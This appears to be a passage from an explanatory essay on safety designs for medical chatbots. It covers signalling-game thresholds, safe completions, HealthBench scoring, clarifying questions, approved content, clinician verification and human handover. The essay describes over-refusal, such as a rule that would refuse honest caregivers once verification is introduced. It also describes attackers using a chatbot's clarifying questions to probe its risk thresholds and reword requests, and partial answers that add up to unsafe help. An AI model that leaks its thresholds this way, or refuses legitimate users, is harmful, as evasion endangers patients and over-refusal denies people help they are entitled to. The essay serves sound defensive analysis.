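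### Clarifying questions as a way to probe

In the thesis's model, attackers adapt by choosing less suspicious messages as their share of all users rises, so the distribution of scores depends on the chatbot's behavior as well as on the users. An attacker who sends a low-scoring message is also more likely to get a harmful answer, because the chatbot underestimates the risk.

Bimaj also finds that clarification can help attackers. The chatbot asks a question to learn about the user, but asking also reveals roughly how it scored the message. With fixed thresholds, the user can infer that the message scored below 0.39 if the chatbot answers, between 0.39 and 0.79 if it asks a question, and above 0.79 if it refuses. Someone searching for a wording that works gets more guidance from three possible responses than from two.

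The thesis gives two conflicting accounts of what attackers then do with this information. In one figure, their messages become more malicious from the first stage to the third. Bimaj explains this as probing, in which attackers start with harmless-looking messages, learn what the chatbot tolerates and then become bolder. According to the caption of the next figure, messages become less malicious over time because attackers grow more cautious. Bimaj treats the two patterns as complementary but doesn't explain when to expect each.

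If attackers become bolder, their last message is the most revealing, and a chatbot that scores each message separately has a good chance of catching it. If they become more cautious, their last message looks the most innocent, and the chatbot should give more weight to what they wrote earlier. The curves can't show which pattern real attackers follow, because they are based on the model's assumptions, not on observations of people trying to get past the chatbot.

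The decision rule doesn't account for probing. The multipliers for clarification stay at 0.7 and 0.2 no matter how attackers respond, although a clarifying question should be less useful once attackers know how to answer it. Bimaj defines separating and pooling equilibria but doesn't work out which of them this game has, which would require solving for the attacker's best strategy along with the chatbot's. Instead, the thesis finds the chatbot's best action for a given p, which is ordinary decision theory and would apply equally to a user who never adapted.

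### The missing comparison

Bimaj presents the signalling game as an improvement on static filters but never tests it against one. The section comparing the model with real chatbots contains no test results. In it, Bimaj argues that deployed systems also estimate risk under uncertainty and describes how the model fits into the clinical chatbot. The thesis shows the chatbot at work in only three conversations, one for each action. It doesn't report how many harmful requests the finished system answered or how many legitimate ones it refused.

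A fair test would give the same messages to a keyword filter, a guard classifier and the three-way rule, and would let users reword their requests after a refusal or a question. It would also include a version of the three-way rule that uses the same intent scores but has only a single threshold for refusal. Without it, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the option to ask or from the intent scores.

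The implemented system is also more static than the theory suggests. Its thresholds and classifier stay fixed, and it scores each message separately instead of updating a belief over the conversation. The only thing that changes during a conversation is whether the chatbot may still ask a question. The chatbot first checks whether a message resembles one in the dataset, and the thesis describes no rule for messages that don't. New wordings, which cause static filters the most trouble, would be the most likely to lack a match.

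The game also leaves out much of the harm that medical chatbots do. Answering an honest user always earns r, even if the answer is bad. Bowen Wan presumably had no wish to misuse the chatbot, so a perfect estimate of her intent would have put p near zero, and the rule would have allowed every request for a new schedule. Someone thinking of self-harm fits neither type of user. The chatbot might refuse that person as an attacker and refer them to a medical professional, but the game includes no action for responding to a crisis. Bimaj suggests adding more types of user in future work, which would help only if the chatbot also had more types of response.

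## Changing the response instead of blocking the question

In Bimaj's game, whether the chatbot should answer depends on how likely the user is to be malicious. That probability matters less if the chatbot can give a response that helps honest users but is of little use to malicious ones.

Suppose someone asks, "How much of my father's heart medicine would be dangerous?" The sender may be a daughter who thinks her father took his tablets twice this morning, or someone who wants to hurt him. A reply that tells the user to call a poison center now, and gives no figure, gives the daughter the help she needs without telling a malicious user the dangerous dose.

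With invented numbers, let a full answer be worth 1 to an honest user and do 99 units of damage when a malicious user gets it. Let a partial answer be worth 0.8 and do 1 unit of damage, and let a refusal count as 0. If p is the probability that the user is malicious, the expected payoffs are:

- Full answer: (1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p
- Partial answer: 0.8(1 − p) − p = 0.8 − 1.8p

A chatbot that could only answer or refuse would have to tell whether p was above or below 1%. If it can also give a partial answer, that is the best choice when p is between about 0.2% and 44%, so a rough estimate of p is enough. The full answer is best below that range, and refusal is best above it. The range shrinks if partial answers disappoint honest users or reveal more than they should.

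### Partial safe answers

OpenAI calls its version of this idea safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how an earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical request in one wording but refused a request for the same information in another. Refusal training had taught o3 to react to the apparent intent of the question, whereas safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer.

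The team first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores an answer's safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Helpfulness can be indirect, so a refusal that points the user to something useful scores higher than a bare one. Invented scores show how the rule works:

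| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with the dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and a number to call | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a completely safe one if it is helpful enough.

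Intent still plays some part. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that would otherwise be allowed. Malicious users can avoid this refusal by not mentioning their purpose, but they then get only the restricted answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a language model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. The controlled comparison is better evidence about the training, because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways. In that comparison, safety improved on requests with unclear intent and stayed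 about the same on the others.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

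The test prompts covered illicit behavior, sexual content, hate speech and private data. Health advice wasn't a listed topic, so applying these results to a question about heart medicine is an extrapolation. Partial answers may also add up to a full one over a conversation. GPT-5.4, a later model in the same line, gave at least one unsafe answer in most of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations.

An answer can look cautious and still reveal too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on biology prompts that could serve good or bad ends. Nine refused fewer than half of the prompts and gave partial help on at least 10%. Some answers objected to the request and then supplied procedural guidance, which a count of refusals wouldn't show.

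A partial answer can also leave out what the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026) therefore scores omissions by how urgent the case is. It cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of clinical errors were omissions.

Later work has tried to measure and refine the method. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents roughly the same task with benign, unclear and malicious intent to test whether a model adjusts how much help it gives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing line between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

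### How HealthBench scores an incomplete answer

A benchmark that records only "answered" or "refused" can't tell a good partial answer from a bad one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives credit piece by piece. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

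score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available,

with negative results counted as zero.

In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 |
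| Mentions giving fluids | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 |

The product under test mentioned fluids but did not call for help or give a dose. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, so its score was 0. If it had opened with a call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68.

An answer with the fluids and the dose but no call for help would still score 5/25, or 0.2, because points for one criterion can offset a failure on another. But in OpenAI's training reward, a safety score of zero cancels the rest of the reward. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory and uses thresholds instead. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians set HealthBench's weights by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another.

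In the hemophilia case, an answer also earns points for giving a dose, which is reasonable when a clinician is asking. HealthBench mainly measures the quality of medical help. An answer loses points for dangerous detail only if a physician wrote a criterion against it, so a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot withholds such detail from people who might misuse it.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases and tests only answers to clinicians. It also adjusts scores for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, an answer's length can influence automated grading.

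### Clarifying questions

A clinician asks a question when the answer could change the advice and it is safe to wait for it. Someone who reports only dizziness could have skipped lunch or be having a stroke. Weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while someone who missed a meal and recovered quickly might need no care.

Chatbots often fail to ask for more information when they should. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) rewrote medical dialogues and patients' questions as the 500 cases of *CARE-Bench*, in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. At 74 of them, the right response was to ask for more information, but the models did so only 19.0% of the time. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the figure rose to 33.5%. When they didn't ask, the models most often recommended a non-urgent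 visit to a doctor.

These figures probably understate how often the models asked questions. GPT-5.5 assigned each response a single action, so a response that mixed questions with advice could count as advice. The researchers also capped the length of responses, which may have affected 14.3% of those written without the instruction, and any cut would have removed questions at the end first.

A question at the end of a long answer may not be much use. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked chatbots about their own health. In one, the chatbot scattered questions through long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. In another, the chatbot asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten participants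 replied, and eight preferred this chatbot to one that answered immediately.

The largest of these studies had 130 participants use Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask questions, in random order. The trained version also showed its best answer so far in a separate column. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged about five turns with the trained version, compared with 3.3 with the ordinary one. The study excluded mental health questions and didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate. The separate column may also partly explain why participants judged the trained version more favorably.

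Other experiments did measure accuracy, but without real patients answering the questions. *MedClarify* (2026) hid parts of published cases and let a system choose follow-up questions by how informative the replies were likely to be. When laboratory findings were hidden, the system's top diagnosis was correct 11.5 percentage points more often than that of a model that answered immediately. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about glucose readings. One round of clarification with a simulated user raised a combined measure of precision and recall by an average of 5.5 points. For one of the four patients, however, the system interpreted the question too narrowly after the clarification.

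In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's evaluation of its own product, physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote answers to the same conversations.

In an emergency, a follow-up question from a chatbot can delay treatment. At the stages where urgent care was needed, the models in *CARE-Bench* failed to recommend it 27% of the time without the short instruction and 24% with it. The paper is inconsistent about which error was most common, though either could keep a patient at home. According to the text, most of these responses recommended non-urgent care, but in the table the most common error without the instruction is asking for more information.

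The chatbot can avoid most of this delay by giving the emergency instruction first and asking its questions afterwards, as the hemophilia criteria require. The daughter should read "call a poison center now" before the chatbot asks which medicine it was. But if every answer starts with a warning, people learn to ignore it.

### Approved content only

Another option is to limit what the chatbot can say. Clinicians approve a set of texts, and the software either displays them as written or lets the language model rephrase them. This is a static safeguard, but it avoids the main weakness of a word list because users can't add a text to the approved set by rewording a question. The worst they can obtain is an approved text meant for someone else, such as a standard maximum dose shown to a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug.

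A looser version checks free-form answers against fixed rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians helped write four such rules for mental health chatbots. One lets the chatbot name and explain a medication but never give a dose or instructions for taking it. This rule would stop a schedule like the one ChatGPT allegedly drew up for Bowen Wan, if the checker recognized it as a schedule.

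A clinical knowledge graph also lets the software control the course of the conversation. Its nodes stand for things such as symptoms, risks and treatments, and its links show how they are related. The software uses the graph to choose the next step, and the language model only puts that step into words. Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026) summarizes a medRxiv preprint by Tao, Fenn and colleagues about C-Mind, a counseling program that uses such a graph, with 354 nodes.

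C-Mind directed 99.1% of 117 written cases to care that matched clinical guidelines. It recognized all 18 high-risk cases and stopped generating text in 16 of them. Without the graph, the language model gave unrequested clinical monologues on every turn, compared with 9% of turns with the graph. It also gave diagnoses and medication advice, which it never did with the graph in place.

Yesil Science concludes that safety comes from constraints and not from larger models. The comparison it describes supports only the claim about constraints, because it tests a model with the graph against a model without one and doesn't show how a larger model would have done. The patients were simulated or scripted, and 18 successes out of 18 can't rule out a miss rate of 15%.

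Even with a correct flowchart, a chatbot can send a patient down the wrong branch if it misunderstands what they type. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) lists errors of this kind in a chatbot that follows established flowcharts. The chatbot asked whether a user was over 50 and had joint pain, and when the test reply was "Absolutely," it recorded the question as unanswered. It also took an initial "No" as disagreement when the details that followed meant yes.

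A chatbot restricted to approved content also has to decline any question its texts don't cover, as some of the cancer chatbots often did.

### Verified access for clinicians

Some people, such as a pharmacist checking a prescription, need the figure and can't work with general guidance. A professional license is much harder to fake than a typed claim to be a pharmacist, so it can work as the kind of signal Spence described.

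In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. The list leaves out other registered nurses, paramedics and family caregivers. Optometry Times (2026) reports that OpenAI plans a pilot for verified clinicians abroad.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* describes a tool for documentation and medical research, not a channel for information withheld from the public, though its verification of clinicians could support such a channel. OpenAI reports that the product beat physician-written answers on HealthBench Professional, but that result does not measure whether the verification keeps impostors out.

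Verification can make things worse for people without credentials. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a toxic amount: 600 clinicians, 300 caregivers and 100 malicious users. All the clinicians verify themselves, and two malicious users borrow a clinician's account.

| Group | Users | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Verified | 602 | 2 | 0.3% |
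| Not verified | 398 | 98 | 25% |

If answering a malicious user does five times as much harm as answering an honest one does good, the signalling game's rule is to answer when p is at most 1/6, or about 17%. Under this rule, the chatbot would answer everyone before verification is introduced. Afterwards, it would refuse all 300 caregivers, although nothing about them has changed. An operator who introduces verified access therefore needs a good partial answer for users who aren't verified.

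A license also does not show the holder's purpose or state of mind. A clinician can misuse information or be in crisis, so verified users still need safeguards for both.

### Handover to a person

Handing the conversation to a person requires a trigger, someone on duty and a limit on how long the patient waits. A referral is weaker because it leaves the patient to contact the professional. The rules in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* require a crisis resource when someone is in crisis and a referral to a professional when the problem is at least moderately severe.

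The trigger largely determines how many staff the operator needs. Yesil Science reports that C-Mind's crisis detector caught 96.7% of crises and had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in a test with 277 adversarial messages. If 100 of 10,000 daily conversations involved a crisis, a detector with those rates would raise about 552 alerts a day, 97 of them real. Staff would need 92 hours a day to read them at ten minutes each.

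False alarms also make people in real crises wait longer. Suppose one nurse can handle s alerts an hour on average, and a alerts arrive. If they arrive at random, vary in length and are handled in order, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the nurse starts on an alert:

wait in hours = a / (s × (s − a)).

For a nurse who can handle six alerts an hour:

| Alerts per hour | Average wait |
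|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes |

At five alerts an hour, preventing two false alarms would cut the wait by 40 minutes. Sorting alerts by urgency also helps, if the sorting is reliable.

The best measured result is still the faster crisis response at the telehealth company that Swaminathan and colleagues studied. A faster response presumably prevents some harm, but their figures don't show how much. Any queue for staff can back up, so the patient should see an emergency number immediately.

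### One question, five responses

Each option would treat the question about the father's heart medicine differently:

| Response | What the daughter gets | What the malicious user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Partial safe answer | Advice to call a poison center now and have the packet ready | The same advice, without a figure |
| Clarifying question | Advice that fits what her father took, after a delay | A chance to invent an accident and press for a figure |
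| Approved content | The approved overdose instructions, if the chatbot identifies the medicine | The same instructions |
| Verified access | Only what unverified users get | The same, unless they have borrowed an account |
| Handover | A person who can question her and stay in contact, after a wait | A person who may become suspicious or may be deceived |

The chatbot can give both users the same partial answer or the same approved text, so it doesn't have to work out who is asking. Either reply works here because the daughter can act without knowing the figure. Neither would be enough for a hospice nurse who asked for the highest safe rate on a patient's pump. She would need verified access or an approved dosing table.

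The person asking about "my father's" tablets might also be the father himself, in despair. A reply without a figure would avoid giving him dangerous information, but only a question or a conversation with a person could reveal that he needed help. For this message, a chatbot could give the poison center's number first, then ask what has happened and whether everyone is safe, and alert staff if the answer is worrying or never comes.
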